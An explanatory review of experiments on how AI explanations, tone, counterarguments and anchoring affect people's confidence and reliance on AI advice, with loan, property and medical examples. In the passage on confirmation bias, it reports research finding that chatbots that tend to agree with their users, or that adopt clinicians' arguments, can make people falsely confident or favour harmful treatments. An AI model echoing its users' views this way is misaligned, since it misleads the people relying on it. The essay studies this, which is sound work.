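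So some people did check the content. But most still accepted the wrong answer, even when the explanation contained the numbers needed to reject it. The comparison is also limited because the contradictions occurred naturally in ChatGPT's text and affected only three questions, which may have been easier for other reasons. And a contradiction might put readers off because it interrupts the flow of the text, so this result can't separate the effect of careful reading from the effect of lost fluency.

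Before the main experiment, the researchers watched 16 people use ChatGPT to answer three questions each. When people revisited the questions and asked ChatGPT follow-ups, their confidence rose in 19 of 47 cases and fell in 8, but they changed their answers in only 3. Some said they felt surer because ChatGPT had repeated itself or given more information. Repetition makes information familiar and so easier to take in, which would fit the fluency account. But people might also reasonably see a repeated answer as a sign that ChatGPT was not guessing.

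### Changing the style but not the reasons

*Plausibility as Failure* (2025) reports that evaluators noticed fewer errors in chatbots' answers as the answers became more fluent and plausible. Fluency may not be the cause, because plausible mistakes are harder to spot however well they are written. A test of fluency alone would keep an explanation's claims the same and change only how easy it is to read.

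Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, came closer to answering this by changing only the tone of explanations. They had 800 online workers each read one moral judgment about a pictured situation, with reasoning written by GPT-4V. The reasoning was either tentative, with words such as "might" and "perhaps", confident, with words such as "clear" and "without doubt", or neutral. The researchers checked that changing the tone didn't change the length. Compared with the neutral tone, a confident tone reduced the odds that people reported an error in the reasoning by about 39%. The confident tone had no detectable effect on how much people agreed with the judgment or trusted the system.

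Style can therefore make people less critical even when the argument stays the same. But "without doubt" is no easier to read than "perhaps", so this effect comes from tone, not fluency. The result also differs from the finding that "I am sure" raised confidence in answers to exam questions. People may have deferred to the AI's certainty on exam questions they couldn't answer, whereas most people already have opinions about right and wrong.

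Park and colleagues also inserted errors into some of the reasoning. People noticed 69% of contradictions and 66% of invented details, but only 39% of missing steps. A missing step leaves the text smooth, so fluency might hide the gap. Missing steps are also harder to find, since a reader can spot a contradiction by comparing two sentences but has to reconstruct the argument to see what is absent.

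None of these experiments varied only how easy an AI explanation was to read and measured the effect on confidence. Schuff and colleagues' comparison of heatmaps with bar charts perhaps comes closest, since both displays gave the same word scores. The heatmaps may have made the classifier feel more predictable because they were easier to read. But they also put each score on the word itself, which may have made the classifier's method seem more obvious.

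A stronger experiment would ask people to rate how easy an explanation felt to read, and would tell half of them that the designers had chosen a clear typeface. If people mistake ease for truth, those told about the typeface should attribute some of the ease to it and be less confident than the others. This would distinguish the effect of fluency from the effects of length, tone and better reasons, which a remark about the typeface should not reduce.

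Easy explanations may also help people catch an AI's mistakes. *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) describes an experiment where people and an AI looked for the exit from a maze. Some participants saw the AI's proposed route highlighted on the maze, while others had to follow written directions such as "left, left, up, right, down". The route was the same, but the highlighted version took much less work to follow. Lim and colleagues cite this research for the idea that people check an AI's answer only when doing so takes little effort. On that view, making an explanation easier to read should make people less likely to follow bad advice, because they can quickly see where the route runs into a wall. The loan officer has no such visible error to look for, and a smooth sentence about debt collections is just as easy to read when the prediction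 is wrong.

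## Do readers use explanations to confirm what they already think?

People seem to give more weight to an AI explanation when it agrees with them. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favor information that agrees with a belief one holds or is testing. It could lead to overconfidence in two ways. Readers may confirm a belief they already hold. For example, a loan officer who has always distrusted applicants with past debt collections may see a long bar for collections in a SHAP chart and feel vindicated. Readers may also confirm an answer the system has just proposed. An officer with no opinion may read that an applicant is likely to default, look for reasons why that might be true, and find some.

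Researchers have studied overconfidence and the use of explanations to confirm existing beliefs separately. The main experiments on existing beliefs measured what people believed and did, but do not show that people became more certain.

### An investment game with LIME

Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2023), in *Expl(AI)ned*, had 607 laypeople from an online platform play the part of investors. For each borrower, an investor could keep 10 units of money or lend them. The investor's money doubled if the borrower repaid and was lost otherwise. The borrowers were real people who had decided in an earlier study whether to repay. Investors saw ten facts about each borrower, such as how competitive, patient and agreeable the person was. The researchers chose unusual traits so that investors would not start with strong opinions about them.

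Everyone made ten decisions alone, then twenty with a model that predicted whether the borrower would repay, and then the original ten again without help. One group saw only the predictions, while the other also saw LIME bars showing how much each trait contributed to them. Comparing decisions across the three stages let the researchers estimate how much weight people gave each trait and whether the explanations had a lasting effect.

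The explanation bars showed that competitiveness counted heavily against a borrower and patience counted heavily in their favour. People already leaned that way before they saw the bars. Afterwards, they gave competitiveness about two and a half times its original weight and patience about 1.6 times, even when the bars were no longer shown. Agreeableness, the trait they had relied on most, hardly affected the model's predictions. People gave it 45% less weight while they could see the bars, then went back to relying on it as before. Predictions without explanations had no significant lasting effect on the weight people gave any trait.

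That looks like confirmation bias, but people may remember long bars better. The traits on which the model agreed with people had the longest bars, while agreeableness had one of the shortest.

The explanations also made people's decisions worse:

| Decisions that earned the most money | Before | With the model | Afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predictions only | 60.3% | 63.1% | 62.7% |
| Predictions and LIME | 60.7% | 57.5% | 56.5% |

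Most of the harm was in decisions about the most competitive borrowers. When the model predicted that one of them would repay, people with explanations refused to lend 46.5% of the time, compared with 21.2% for people who saw only predictions. These refusals were mistakes, since people with explanations lent to such borrowers 53.5% of the time and were right equally often, which makes sense only if practically all of the borrowers repaid.

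Greater trust in the model can't explain this. People with explanations expected it to be right 71.8% of the time and people without them expected 70.6%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The explanations also led people to give the prediction itself 27% less weight. People instead relied more on their existing belief that competitive people don't repay. The harm came from rejecting good advice rather than from relying too much on the model.

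The mistake amounts to double counting. The model had already accounted for a borrower's competitiveness when it predicted repayment, and people then held that trait against the borrower again. Someone with no prior opinion could make the same mistake after seeing a long bar, so this result doesn't prove that the explanation worked by confirming a belief.

### How property experts changed their minds

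In their other experiment, Bauer and colleagues measured beliefs directly. They asked 153 German property professionals how much three features added to or subtracted from a flat's listing price per square metre. The features were the city (Frankfurt or Cologne), a balcony, and the share of Green voters in the district. The professionals entered each amount with a slider and rated their confidence in it from 1 to 5. They then estimated the prices of eight flats, either alone, with a model's predictions, or with its predictions and SHAP values in euros. Finally, they set the sliders again for the original flats.

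Experts who had seen SHAP values changed their beliefs by an average of 299 euros. The average was about 166 euros for those who had worked alone and 165 for those who had seen only predictions. To find out what drove the change, the researchers treated each new belief as a weighted average:

new belief = a × old belief + (1 − a) × SHAP value

An expert with a = 1 has ignored the explanation, and one with a = 0 has adopted it completely. The researchers estimated the weights by regression and let the weight on the SHAP value depend on whether that value agreed with the expert's old belief, meaning that both had the same sign (positive if the feature raises the price, negative if it lowers it). They also compared confident beliefs (rated 4 or 5) with tentative ones.

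| | All beliefs | Tentative | Confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on the old belief | 0.492 | 0.483 | 0.496 |
| Weight on a SHAP value that disagreed | 0.303 | 0.344 | 0.145 |
| Weight on a SHAP value that agreed | 0.469 | 0.451 | 0.446 |
| Pull of a +600 euro value that disagreed | 182 euros | 206 euros | 87 euros |
| Pull of a +600 euro value that agreed | 281 euros | 271 euros | 268 euros |

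Suppose the SHAP value for a district with many Green voters is +600 euros, which is close to the values the experts saw. If an expert already thought that such a district added 400 euros, the new belief is 0.492 × 400 + 281 = 478 euros. If the expert thought that it subtracted 400 euros, the new belief is 0.492 × (−400) + 182 = −15 euros. (These sums leave out the regression's other terms, so they only illustrate the weights.)

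The expert who disagreed with the chart therefore moved much further, by 385 euros compared with 78, but still showed confirmation bias. The expert gave up the old view without quite accepting the new one, stopping at −15 euros. Giving the chart the same weight as one that agreed with the expert would have led to about +85.

The experts' confidence seems to have mattered only when the chart contradicted their beliefs. Confident and tentative beliefs moved almost equally towards a chart that supported them, but confident beliefs moved less than half as far as tentative ones towards a chart that contradicted them. The experts seem to have defended their firm views more than they sought support for them. This is uncertain, though, because the published standard errors suggest that the gap between supporting and contradicting charts was not reliably larger for confident beliefs than for tentative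 ones. The weight of about 0.49 on old beliefs is not evidence of confirmation bias, because a first impression can influence later judgments for other reasons.

The regression could also exaggerate the bias. A slider setting is only a rough record of what someone believes, so part of the old belief's influence goes unmeasured. Some of that influence would be counted as the chart's, making charts that agree with the belief look more influential and charts that disagree look less so, even if the experts had treated all charts alike. This should be less of a problem for confident beliefs, assuming people set those sliders more precisely, yet the asymmetry was largest for those beliefs. Researchers could check by running the same analysis on experts who never saw the SHAP values, since any asymmetry in that group couldn't come from reading them.

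The experts also applied what they had learned where it might not hold. At the end, each expert priced a flat in Chemnitz, a mid-sized city in eastern Germany with a very different property market. Those who had seen SHAP values for Frankfurt and Cologne gave an average of 3,140 euros per square metre if the district had few Green voters and 6,092 if it had many. The averages for those who had seen only predictions were 5,141 and 4,600. The experts had evidently learned a general rule about Green voters from the explanations, although this did not make their estimates significantly less accurate.

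These results show that explanations can change beliefs unevenly, but not that they make people overconfident. In von Zahn and colleagues' loan experiment, people who found the model's approach similar to their own did not become noticeably more confident, which is some evidence against the idea that agreement inflates confidence.

### Would a rational person do the same?

Bauer and colleagues argue that a Bayesian, someone who revises beliefs according to the rules of probability, would give an explanation the same weight whether or not it agreed with what they already believed. That is right if the person knows how reliable the explanation is. Otherwise, agreement is evidence that the explanation is reliable. For example, if a stranger confidently says that Paris is in Germany, the listener learns more about the stranger's reliability than about where Paris is.

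Suppose an expert believes that many Green voters add 400 euros to the price, with a standard deviation of 300. The expert thinks SHAP values are equally likely to be good, with a typical error of 200 euros, or bad, with a typical error of 1,000. If all these uncertainties follow a normal distribution, the expert should move this far towards the chart:

- if it is good: 300² / (300² + 200²) = 69% of the way
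- if it is bad: 300² / (300² + 1000²) = 8% of the way

A SHAP value of +600 euros is only 200 euros from the expert's own estimate, and a gap that small is much more likely if the chart is good. By Bayes's rule, the probability that the chart is good rises from 50% to 72%, so the expert should move 0.72 × 69% + 0.28 × 8%, or about 52% of the way toward it. If the expert had started at −400 euros, the same value would be 1,000 euros away. The probability would then fall to 9%, and the expert should move only about 14% of the way.

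With these invented numbers, a perfectly rational expert shows a larger asymmetry than the real experts did. Other evidence suggests that people were judging the source. Bauer, von Zahn and Hinz (2021) report in an earlier working paper, also called *Expl(AI)ned*, that people's trust in the model's accuracy affected how much the explanations changed their beliefs in the investment game.

The Bayesian account doesn't explain why confident experts gave agreeing charts as much weight as tentative experts did. On that account, an expert with a firmer belief should move less towards any chart, including one that agrees. If the standard deviation in the example were 150 euros instead of 300, the expert should move only 28% of the way towards the agreeing chart, not 52%. Some confirmation bias may therefore remain after allowing for reasonable doubts about the source.

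Researchers could separate confirmation bias from distrust of charts that are far from what people believe by comparing charts that are equally far. Suppose one expert believes an effect is +100 euros and sees a chart showing +600, while another believes it is −100 and sees +400. Both charts are 500 euros from what the expert believes, but only the second has the opposite sign. If distance alone makes a chart seem unreliable, both experts should give their charts the same weight, whereas confirmation bias would lead the first expert to give the chart more weight than the second does.

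People can become overconfident even when they reason sensibly, because agreement is good evidence only when the source reached its view independently. A credit model trained on a bank's past decisions may agree with the loan officers because it has learned their mistakes.

Chatbots make this worse because users reveal their own views when talking to them. The essay *Talking to Ourselves Through a Smart Mirror* (2026) argues that people ask leading questions and then treat the answers as independent confirmation. It cites formal models in which a chatbot with a mild tendency to agree with its user can make even an ideal Bayesian falsely confident, despite the user being warned about the chatbot. Doctors may face the same risk. In the simulated conversations of *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations* (2026), clinicians' arguments influenced which diagnoses and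 treatments language models favoured, for better and for worse. A doctor who then asks the model to explain its diagnosis may get their own reasoning back. The property experts didn't have this problem, because the SHAP values didn't depend on what they had said.

### Why reasons for an answer make it seem more likely

The undecided loan officer has no belief to defend until the system proposes an answer. The officer may then become more confident in that answer by explaining why it might be true. In his review *Explanation, Imagination, and Confidence in Judgment* (1991), the psychologist Derek Koehler reported that people become more confident that something is true when they explain why it might be, or imagine that it is. He argued that they temporarily assume it is true and see how well it accounts for the evidence, while neglecting the alternatives.

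Suppose a loan officer reads an AI's rationale that an applicant will probably default because of recent debt collections. The officer assumes for a moment that this is true and looks through the file. The debt collections fit, and so does the heavy use of credit. Even a new and better-paid job can fit, if the officer starts to wonder whether it will last. Because the officer doesn't also check how well the file would fit someone who repays, everything seems to point to default, although some of it fits repayment just as well.

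Psychologists Tešić and Hahn write that research has consistently found this effect of explanations on confidence. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman discuss a rival account, in which explaining an outcome makes arguments for it easier to think of. Both accounts predict that a one-sided rationale will be persuasive, but they differ on predictions given without reasons. If Koehler is right, just asking the officer to suppose that the applicant defaults should raise the officer's confidence in that outcome. Much of this research had people come up with their own explanations, which takes more thought than reading one from an AI.

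The experiments in *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) tested whether people become overconfident because they neglect reasons against their answers. Seventy-three volunteers answered general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether the Sabines belonged to ancient India or ancient Rome, and stated the probability that they were right. For another set of questions, they first wrote down every reason they could find for and against each option. Their overconfidence fell from 9.1 percentage points to 2.8, partly because they became less confident and partly because they got more answers right.

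The researchers then asked 200 other volunteers to choose an answer and then give just one or two reasons. Each person also answered questions without giving reasons.

| Reasons requested | Overconfidence without reasons | With reasons | Calibration score without reasons | With reasons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One for the chosen answer | 9.8 points | 9.4 points | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One against it | 7.4 points | 5.2 points | 0.015 | 0.009 |
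| One of each | 6.7 points | 5.7 points | 0.012 | 0.006 |

Calibration improved significantly only when people gave just a reason against their chosen answer. Koriat and colleagues suggest that asking for a supporting reason changed nothing because people had already thought of one. They were puzzled that asking for both kinds of reason didn't help more, and noticed that the opposing reason often merely qualified the supporting one.

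The figures don't clearly support that conclusion. Calibration improved by 0.006 both for people who gave an opposing reason and for people who gave one supporting and one opposing reason, so there is little evidence that the two tasks had different effects. The fall in overconfidence from 7.4 to 5.2 points was not significant either.

The volunteers who listed every reason and rated how strong each one was were more confident when their first reason for the chosen answer was stronger (a correlation of 0.66). The strength of their first reason against it had practically no relationship with their confidence (−0.02). Writing down opposing reasons may have made people more cautious in general, but they hardly used those reasons to decide which answers to doubt.

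A one-sided AI explanation could still be harmful, even though supporting reasons had no effect on these volunteers. They were writing down reasons they already had, for answers they had chosen themselves. An AI can supply reasons that the reader would never have thought of, for an answer the reader might not have chosen. That may be why explanations raised confidence in the experiment with the fictional AI Theta.

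### Arguments for and against an AI's answer

Koriat and colleagues' research helped inspire practical ways to reduce overconfidence. *Known Unknowns* (2015) mentions prompting people to consider the alternative and, relatedly, having a team member argue for it as devil's advocate. A language model can easily play devil's advocate instead.

Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, tested the idea with ChatGPT, which then ran on GPT-3.5. They split 80 crowdworkers into five groups of 16 and asked each person to judge whether 20 difficult factual claims were true. One group read ChatGPT's verdict and its explanation. Another read an argument that the claim was true beside an argument that it was false. A third read passages from Wikipedia, a fourth read those passages together with ChatGPT's explanation, and a fifth had no help.

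| Accuracy | No help | Wikipedia passages | Verdict and explanation | Arguments on both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When ChatGPT's verdict was right | 61% | 79% | 87% | 73% |
| When ChatGPT's verdict was wrong | 49% | 54% | 35% | 56% |

Compared with the one-sided explanation, the two-sided arguments raised people's accuracy by 21 percentage points when ChatGPT was wrong but lowered it by 14 when ChatGPT was right. The gains and losses would cancel out if ChatGPT were right 60% of the time, because 0.4 × 21 = 0.6 × 14. It was right about 78% of the time, so people did better overall with the one-sided explanation. A bank with an accurate model could face the same trade-off.

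The people who saw both arguments also weren't shown ChatGPT's verdict, which alone may explain why they repeated fewer of its mistakes. However, when ChatGPT had to argue against a claim it judged true, it sometimes revealed its verdict by writing that the claim was true. In 27% of the reasons people gave for their decisions, they said that both arguments supported the same answer.

More often, in 42% of cases, people said they had gone with the stronger argument. That works only if the model produces stronger arguments for true claims than for false ones. One false claim was that Joe Torre ranked third among baseball managers for career wins, when he ranked fifth. ChatGPT's argument for the claim included the false ranking and misled some readers.

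The experiment with DeepSeek's answers to engineering-exam questions avoids the problem of the missing verdict, because everyone saw the answer. Adding arguments against the answer made people less likely to accept wrong answers and, to a lesser extent, right ones. The groups were small, so the differences only suggest that the counterarguments themselves had an effect.

The loss when the AI is right may be avoidable. In Cohen and colleagues' law-school experiment, ChatGPT-5's comments on all four options helped students whether its answer was right or wrong. A stronger model may write more convincing reasons for the right option than for the others. However, the experiment compared these comments with no explanation, not with a one-sided explanation.

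Si and colleagues also asked people to rate their confidence on a five-step scale, which they converted to a 0-to-1 scale. Confidence averaged more than 0.6 even for wrong judgments. People who read ChatGPT's one-sided or two-sided explanations were less confident than people who read Wikipedia passages, both when they were right and when they were wrong. That doesn't fit well with the idea that one-sided explanations are especially good at inflating confidence, since the passages made people more confident than the explanations did without making them more accurate overall. The two-sided explanations don't seem to have solved the problem either, because they also lowered confidence when people were right.

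### Counterarguments for doctors

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) tested counterarguments with doctors as well as laypeople. The 20 doctors in each group diagnosed synthetic patients from descriptions of their symptoms, and the 30 laypeople in each group answered school science questions. For each of 30 problems, participants answered alone, saw an AI's answer and its stated confidence, and gave a final answer. They then learned the correct answer and rated their trust in the AI from 0 to 10.

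The researchers simulated the AI so they could control how often it was right. If a doctor's first diagnosis differed from the AI's, the doctor switched to a wrong AI diagnosis 26% of the time when trust in the AI was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. High trust in an AI could lead people to look less hard for reasons against its answer, so a counterargument should help.

GPT-4o wrote the counterarguments, which kept the AI's answer but gave one or two reasons it might be wrong, for example by saying that bronchitis was the likely diagnosis but something else was possible. When people saw them only at moments of high trust, overreliance at those moments fell by 10–23% across the tasks and the accuracy of final answers rose by 8–20%. When the counterarguments always appeared, the benefits were smaller, and laypeople working with an AI that overstated its confidence did worse at moments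 of high trust than people who never saw any. The researchers suspect that people examine counterarguments less closely when they see them every time.

The counterarguments may have worked partly by slowing people down, rather than through their content alone. In another experiment, the researchers made laypeople with high trust wait ten seconds before answering and gave them no new information. This also reduced overreliance. A study could separate the two effects by comparing the counterarguments with an equally long text that gives no reason to doubt the answer.

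Here too, one-sided explanations made people less likely to reject correct answers at moments of low trust. But showing them to the doctors every time made their diagnoses less accurate, as one would expect if doctors who already trusted the AI took the explanations as further support.

Doctors may not welcome explanations that mention alternative diagnoses. In *A User Study Evaluating Argumentative Explanations in Diagnostic Decision Support* (2025), physicians rated several kinds of argument for a diagnosis. Some arguments named other possible diagnoses, and the researchers expected physicians to find these more complete, but simpler arguments based on feature attributions got better ratings. Most physicians also said they would be unlikely to use any of the arguments to explain a case to a colleague. The study measured opinions, so the less popular arguments might still have helped physicians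 catch mistakes.

A more radical proposal is to stop giving recommendations. Under this approach, which the computer scientist Tim Miller calls evaluative AI, the system presents evidence for and against several possible answers and the user decides. *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) argues that this suits high-stakes work such as medicine, where people have time to explore the options, but warns that it takes more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

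*Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI* (2026) proposes that such a system should also rank the possibilities. A doctor would see a list of diagnoses, with the one the system rates as best supported at the top. The ranking would not be a final decision, but the top diagnosis would still give the doctor an answer to confirm. The screen would also show the evidence against that diagnosis, but Koriat and colleagues' volunteers made little use of opposing reasons even when they had written them down themselves.

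## Do highlights and first impressions act as anchors?

The property experts studied by Bauer and colleagues still gave their earlier beliefs about half of the weight when they revised them after seeing SHAP values. One possible reason is anchoring, in which a first value or impression influences later judgments. Researchers who study AI use the word for three different things: an AI's answer influencing the user's judgment, early experience with a system setting the user's opinion of it, and a highlighted region keeping the user from looking elsewhere. Only the research on early experience has found a change in people's confidence, and in that research explanations also affected confidence.

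### A number from a wheel

Tversky and Kahneman (1974), in *Judgment under Uncertainty*, rigged a wheel of numbers to stop at 10 or 65. They asked people whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below that number, and then asked them to estimate it. People who saw 10 estimated 25%, and those who saw 65 estimated 45%. The number on the wheel was irrelevant to the question, so any influence it had was a mistake.

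Tversky and Kahneman thought anchoring happens because people start from the anchor, adjust towards a more plausible value and stop too soon. This is a form of satisficing, or settling for the first answer that seems good enough. *Judgment under Uncertainty* describes such shortcuts as usually effective.

In 1997, Fritz Strack and Thomas Mussweiler proposed a different mechanism. They argued that people briefly consider whether the anchor could be the right answer, which brings to mind facts that fit it. Those facts remain easy to recall even after people reject the anchor. This is close to Koehler's account of why explaining an outcome makes it seem more likely.

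The two accounts suggest different roles for an AI explanation. If people stop adjusting away from the anchor too soon, giving them more time should help, whatever the explanation contains. If they are recalling facts that fit the anchor, a one-sided explanation could strengthen the anchor by supplying more such facts.

### When the anchor is an AI's answer

When a model predicts a default risk of 31%, it calculates that number from the applicant's data, unlike a random number from a wheel, so a loan officer should usually move their own estimate towards it. This makes it hard to tell when the officer has moved too far.

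Rastogi, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Deciding Fast and Slow*, express the problem as a formula. Applied to the loan officer, it reads:

odds of default = (evidence in the file)^α × (evidence from the AI's answer)^β × (prior odds)^γ

Each kind of evidence is expressed as a ratio, its probability if the applicant will default divided by its probability if they won't. For someone who follows the rules of probability, α, β and γ all equal 1. Anchoring on the AI's answer means β is above 1, and confirmation bias means γ is above 1.

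Suppose, with invented numbers, that the prior odds are even and the file favours repayment by three to one. The AI predicts default. If it is right 70% of the time, both for applicants who repay and for those who default, its prediction favours default by 0.70 / 0.30 = 2.33 to one.

| Loan officer | AI's accuracy, as the officer sees it | β | Odds of default | Probability of default |
|---|---|---|---|---|
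| Weighs the AI's answer correctly | 70% | 1 | 2.33 / 3 = 0.78 | 44% |
| Anchors on the AI's answer | 70% | 2 | 2.33² / 3 = 1.81 | 64% |
| Believes the AI is more accurate | 85% | 1 | 5.67 / 3 = 1.89 | 65% |

The last two officers both expect a default with almost the same confidence. The first of them gives the AI's answer too much weight, while the other reasons correctly from a wrong belief about the AI's accuracy. An experimenter who sees only their decisions can't tell them apart.

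Rastogi and colleagues' experiments have this problem. The researchers asked 47 US workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to predict whether students would pass a class. The workers saw ten facts about each student and a simple statistical model's prediction. To induce anchoring, the researchers told the workers that the model was 85% accurate and chose 15 practice cases on which it had that accuracy. The model was right about 70% of the time on the data used to build it. In the main task, the researchers also reversed eight of the model's 36 answers, so only 58% of the answers shown were correct.

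Each worker had 10, 15, 20 or 25 seconds per student, in blocks of nine students. Workers disagreed with the reversed answers 48% of the time when they had 10 seconds and 67% when they had 25. Rastogi and colleagues conclude that extra time helped people adjust away from the anchor.

Collins (2025), in *Is following AI advice "anchoring bias"?*, objects that the workers had good reason to trust the model, because the researchers had told them it was accurate and shown them practice cases that confirmed it. He also points out that the effect of time was barely significant, and that the workers may have simply accepted the AI's answer unless they saw a clear reason not to, rather than adjusting from it. Extra time also lets people read more of the facts about a student, which would help them find mistakes even if they had no anchor. Testing a group without the AI's answers at both 10 and 25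 seconds would have shown how much of the improvement came from reading.

A second experiment, with 479 workers, did include a group without AI, though only at 25 seconds. This time the model lacked three facts that the workers could see.

| Group | Accuracy overall | Accuracy when the AI was wrong and had low confidence |
|---|---|---|
| No AI, 25 seconds | 61.9% | 61.8% |
| AI, 18 seconds | 61.5% | 36.4% |
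| AI, 10 or 25 seconds at random | 61.1% | 36.2% |
| AI, 25 seconds when its confidence was low, otherwise 10 | 61.0% | 37.5% |
| The same, with the AI's confidence shown | 61.9% | 43.8% |

The AI's wrong answers clearly made people less accurate. But overall accuracy was almost the same in every group, because the AI's right answers helped about as much as its wrong ones hurt. As Collins argues, people could have avoided the harm completely only by ignoring the AI, which would also have meant losing the benefit.

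Collins thinks people usually move too little towards a good model's predictions. He reanalysed a 2018 experiment by Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues in which some people could change ten of a model's predictions. On average, their changes made the predictions less accurate.

These experiments provide little evidence about explanations or confidence. The first gave workers no explanations. In the second, what the researchers call an explanation was a label giving the AI's confidence as low or high, with no reason for its answer. Workers in the first experiment rated their own confidence as low, medium or high, but the article's main results concern only whether they agreed with the AI. If an AI's answer is an anchor, it can evidently change people's choices without making them feel surer, as happened in Cohen and colleagues' staged puzzles.

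A better test would make the AI's answer uninformative. Researchers could tell loan officers that the default risk on the screen is for a different, randomly chosen applicant. If the officers' estimates still moved towards it, that would be anchoring in Tversky and Kahneman's sense.

### Used cars and a €60,000 advertisement

Haag, Stingl and colleagues (2023), in *Overcoming Anchoring Bias*, tested whether an advertisement could act as an anchor. They asked 390 people in Germany to estimate the fair market price of six used cars. Some of the listings appeared with an advertisement for garages that showed a price of €60,000. In an experiment without asking prices, the average estimate was €10,419 with the advertisement and €9,419 without it, a difference that was only just statistically significant.

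The researchers also tested whether SHAP charts of a model's price predictions could protect people from anchors. The charts did not significantly change the effect of the advertisement or of an asking price. The researchers leave open whether explanations can themselves act as anchors.

In the experiment with asking prices, some people saw a traffic light that rated the price as fair, moderate or unfair according to the model. The light mainly encouraged people to accept fair prices and did little to make them resist unfair ones. When the price was fair, people with the light gave estimates €1,917 closer to it than people with no help, or €2,659 closer if they also saw a SHAP chart. When the price was unfair, their estimates were only €459 further from it with the light alone and €114 further with the light and chart. Those differences are small beside the standard errors of more than €800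 in the analysis. Haag and colleagues report that the light, with or without the chart, reduced the influence of unfair prices, which is a stronger conclusion than their figures support.

The asking prices may not have done much harm anyway. According to the model, the six cars were worth about €14,000 on average. Comparable groups estimated €9,419 when they saw no price and €10,925 when they saw one, so the supposedly harmful anchor moved people in the right direction. (The two groups came from different recruitment companies, so other differences may have contributed.)

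In the Behavioural Insights Team's *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025), 3,793 British and American adults responded to scenarios that tested four biases, including anchoring. The study found that AI could reduce bias, but its effect depended on the bias and on the design of the AI.

### Early successes and early mistakes

Unlike highlights, first impressions concern the system rather than a particular answer. A loan officer whose first ten cases with a model go well may still think highly of it after it makes a run of mistakes. If people weighed all their experience equally, the order of the successes and mistakes wouldn't matter.

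In *Anchoring Bias Affects Mental Model Formation and User Reliance* (2021), Nourani, Roy and colleagues tested this with 110 university students and a system that searched cooking videos. A neural network labeled the actions, objects and places in each frame, and a second model cleaned up the labels. Students could search for an activity, such as washing a carrot in the sink, and the system sorted 30 videos into matches and non-matches.

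The students used it to check whether kitchen staff were following rules such as "Carrots are only cut on rectangular cutting boards". Four rules involved things the system recognised well, and four involved things it often missed or misidentified, such as pineapples. Everyone saw the same rules, but about half of the students started with those the system handled well and the rest with those it handled poorly.

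About half of each group also saw explanations. When these students opened a video, the screen marked the segments the system had used for its answer. For each segment, it listed the three most likely activities and showed the system's confidence in each component, such as "carrot" or "sink". The other students saw only the video and the system's answer.

Afterwards, the students estimated how accurately the system recognised particular things. They also looked at 12 video frames and predicted whether the system would match each one to a given search. For both tasks, they rated their confidence in each answer as low or high.

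| | Strengths first, compared with weaknesses first | Explanations, compared with none |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes about the kitchen rules | More | No significant difference |
| Estimated accuracy on the system's strengths | Higher, and closer to the truth | No significant difference |
| Confidence in those estimates | Higher | No significant difference |
| Correct predictions of the system's answers | No significant difference | 59.9%, compared with 60.1% |
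| Confidence in those predictions | Higher among students without explanations | Higher, especially after seeing weaknesses first |

Students who saw the system's strengths first made more mistakes about the rules, and explanations didn't change this effect. Nourani and colleagues conclude that a good first impression made these students rely on the system too much. The effect of order was modest, accounting for about 6% of the variation in mistakes.

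Fatigue could also have caused those extra mistakes. The students who began with the system's strengths reached its weaknesses at the end of the task, when they may have been less willing to watch videos and check its answers. They would then have missed more of its mistakes even if they had formed no impression of it.

The estimates of the system's accuracy are better evidence that first impressions act as anchors. Students who began with the system's weaknesses underestimated its strengths, even though they had just seen it do well. If recent experience had mattered most, they should have given the higher estimates. However, those in this group who saw explanations also said they used them less than students who had started with the strengths. They may have learned less about what the system could do because they had stopped paying attention to it.

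The most important result for overconfidence is that students who saw explanations were more often confident in their predictions of the system's answers, but no more accurate. Both groups were right about 60% of the time, when guessing would have given 50%. Some students used the same system without explanations, so this comes close to the direct test of the illusion of understanding that Chromik and colleagues' experiment lacked.

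The experiment shows that explanations raised the students' confidence without improving accuracy. Nourani and colleagues call the students overconfident, which goes a little too far, because a student who marked "high" may have meant 60% sure.

Explanations also removed most of the effect of order on this kind of confidence. Without explanations, students who saw the system's weaknesses first were less confident than those who saw its strengths first, because seeing it fail early made them doubt that they could predict it. Among students who got explanations, those who started with the weaknesses were confident too, so order made no significant difference. The explanations seem to have removed the doubt without giving students the knowledge to justify more confidence.

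The experiment doesn't show why explanations made students more confident. Those who saw explanations made fewer searches for each rule, so they didn't gain confidence by testing the system more. They may have thought the marked segments showed how the system worked, or they may have been reassured that it could give reasons at all.

*On the Importance of User Backgrounds and Impressions*, a longer 2022 article by Nourani, Roy and colleagues, describes the same experiment, so the two publications count as one result. The article adds a framework of how people's backgrounds and past experience affect their use of AI. It also describes experiments by Winston Sieck and Hal Arkes in which people predicted jurors' opinions with help from a statistical model. The researchers said the model was 77% accurate, but people generally preferred their gut feeling. A bad first impression could do similar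 harm if it leads people to ignore a good model.

### Order effects when people correct the explanations

More recent experiments found much weaker order effects. *Human Cognitive Biases in Explanation-Based Interaction* (Pesenti, Tentori and colleagues, 2025) studied a kind of debugging in which people correct a model's explanations and engineers use the corrections to improve the model. Participants saw blurred photographs, each with a box showing where an AI had supposedly found a face. They had six seconds to confirm the box or drag it to the right place. The AI was fictitious, so the researchers could decide which boxes were wrong.

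In the first experiment, 359 people each checked 40 photographs. The AI was right on 60% of them overall in all three groups, but its accuracy rose from 40% in the first half to 80% in the second for one group, fell from 80% to 40% for another, and stayed at 60% for the third. The groups placed the boxes about equally well and gave almost identical ratings of the AI's accuracy and trustworthiness.

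Order did affect how closely people followed wrong boxes on difficult photographs. People who saw most of the AI's mistakes early chose boxes that overlapped with its wrong boxes by 19% on average, compared with 24% in the other two groups. That difference is larger than it looks, because even perfectly placed boxes would have overlapped with the wrong ones by 12.5%, since half of the wrong boxes covered a quarter of the correct area. Early mistakes seem to have made people noticeably less willing to follow the AI when they couldn't see the face clearly, although they didn't report trusting it any less.

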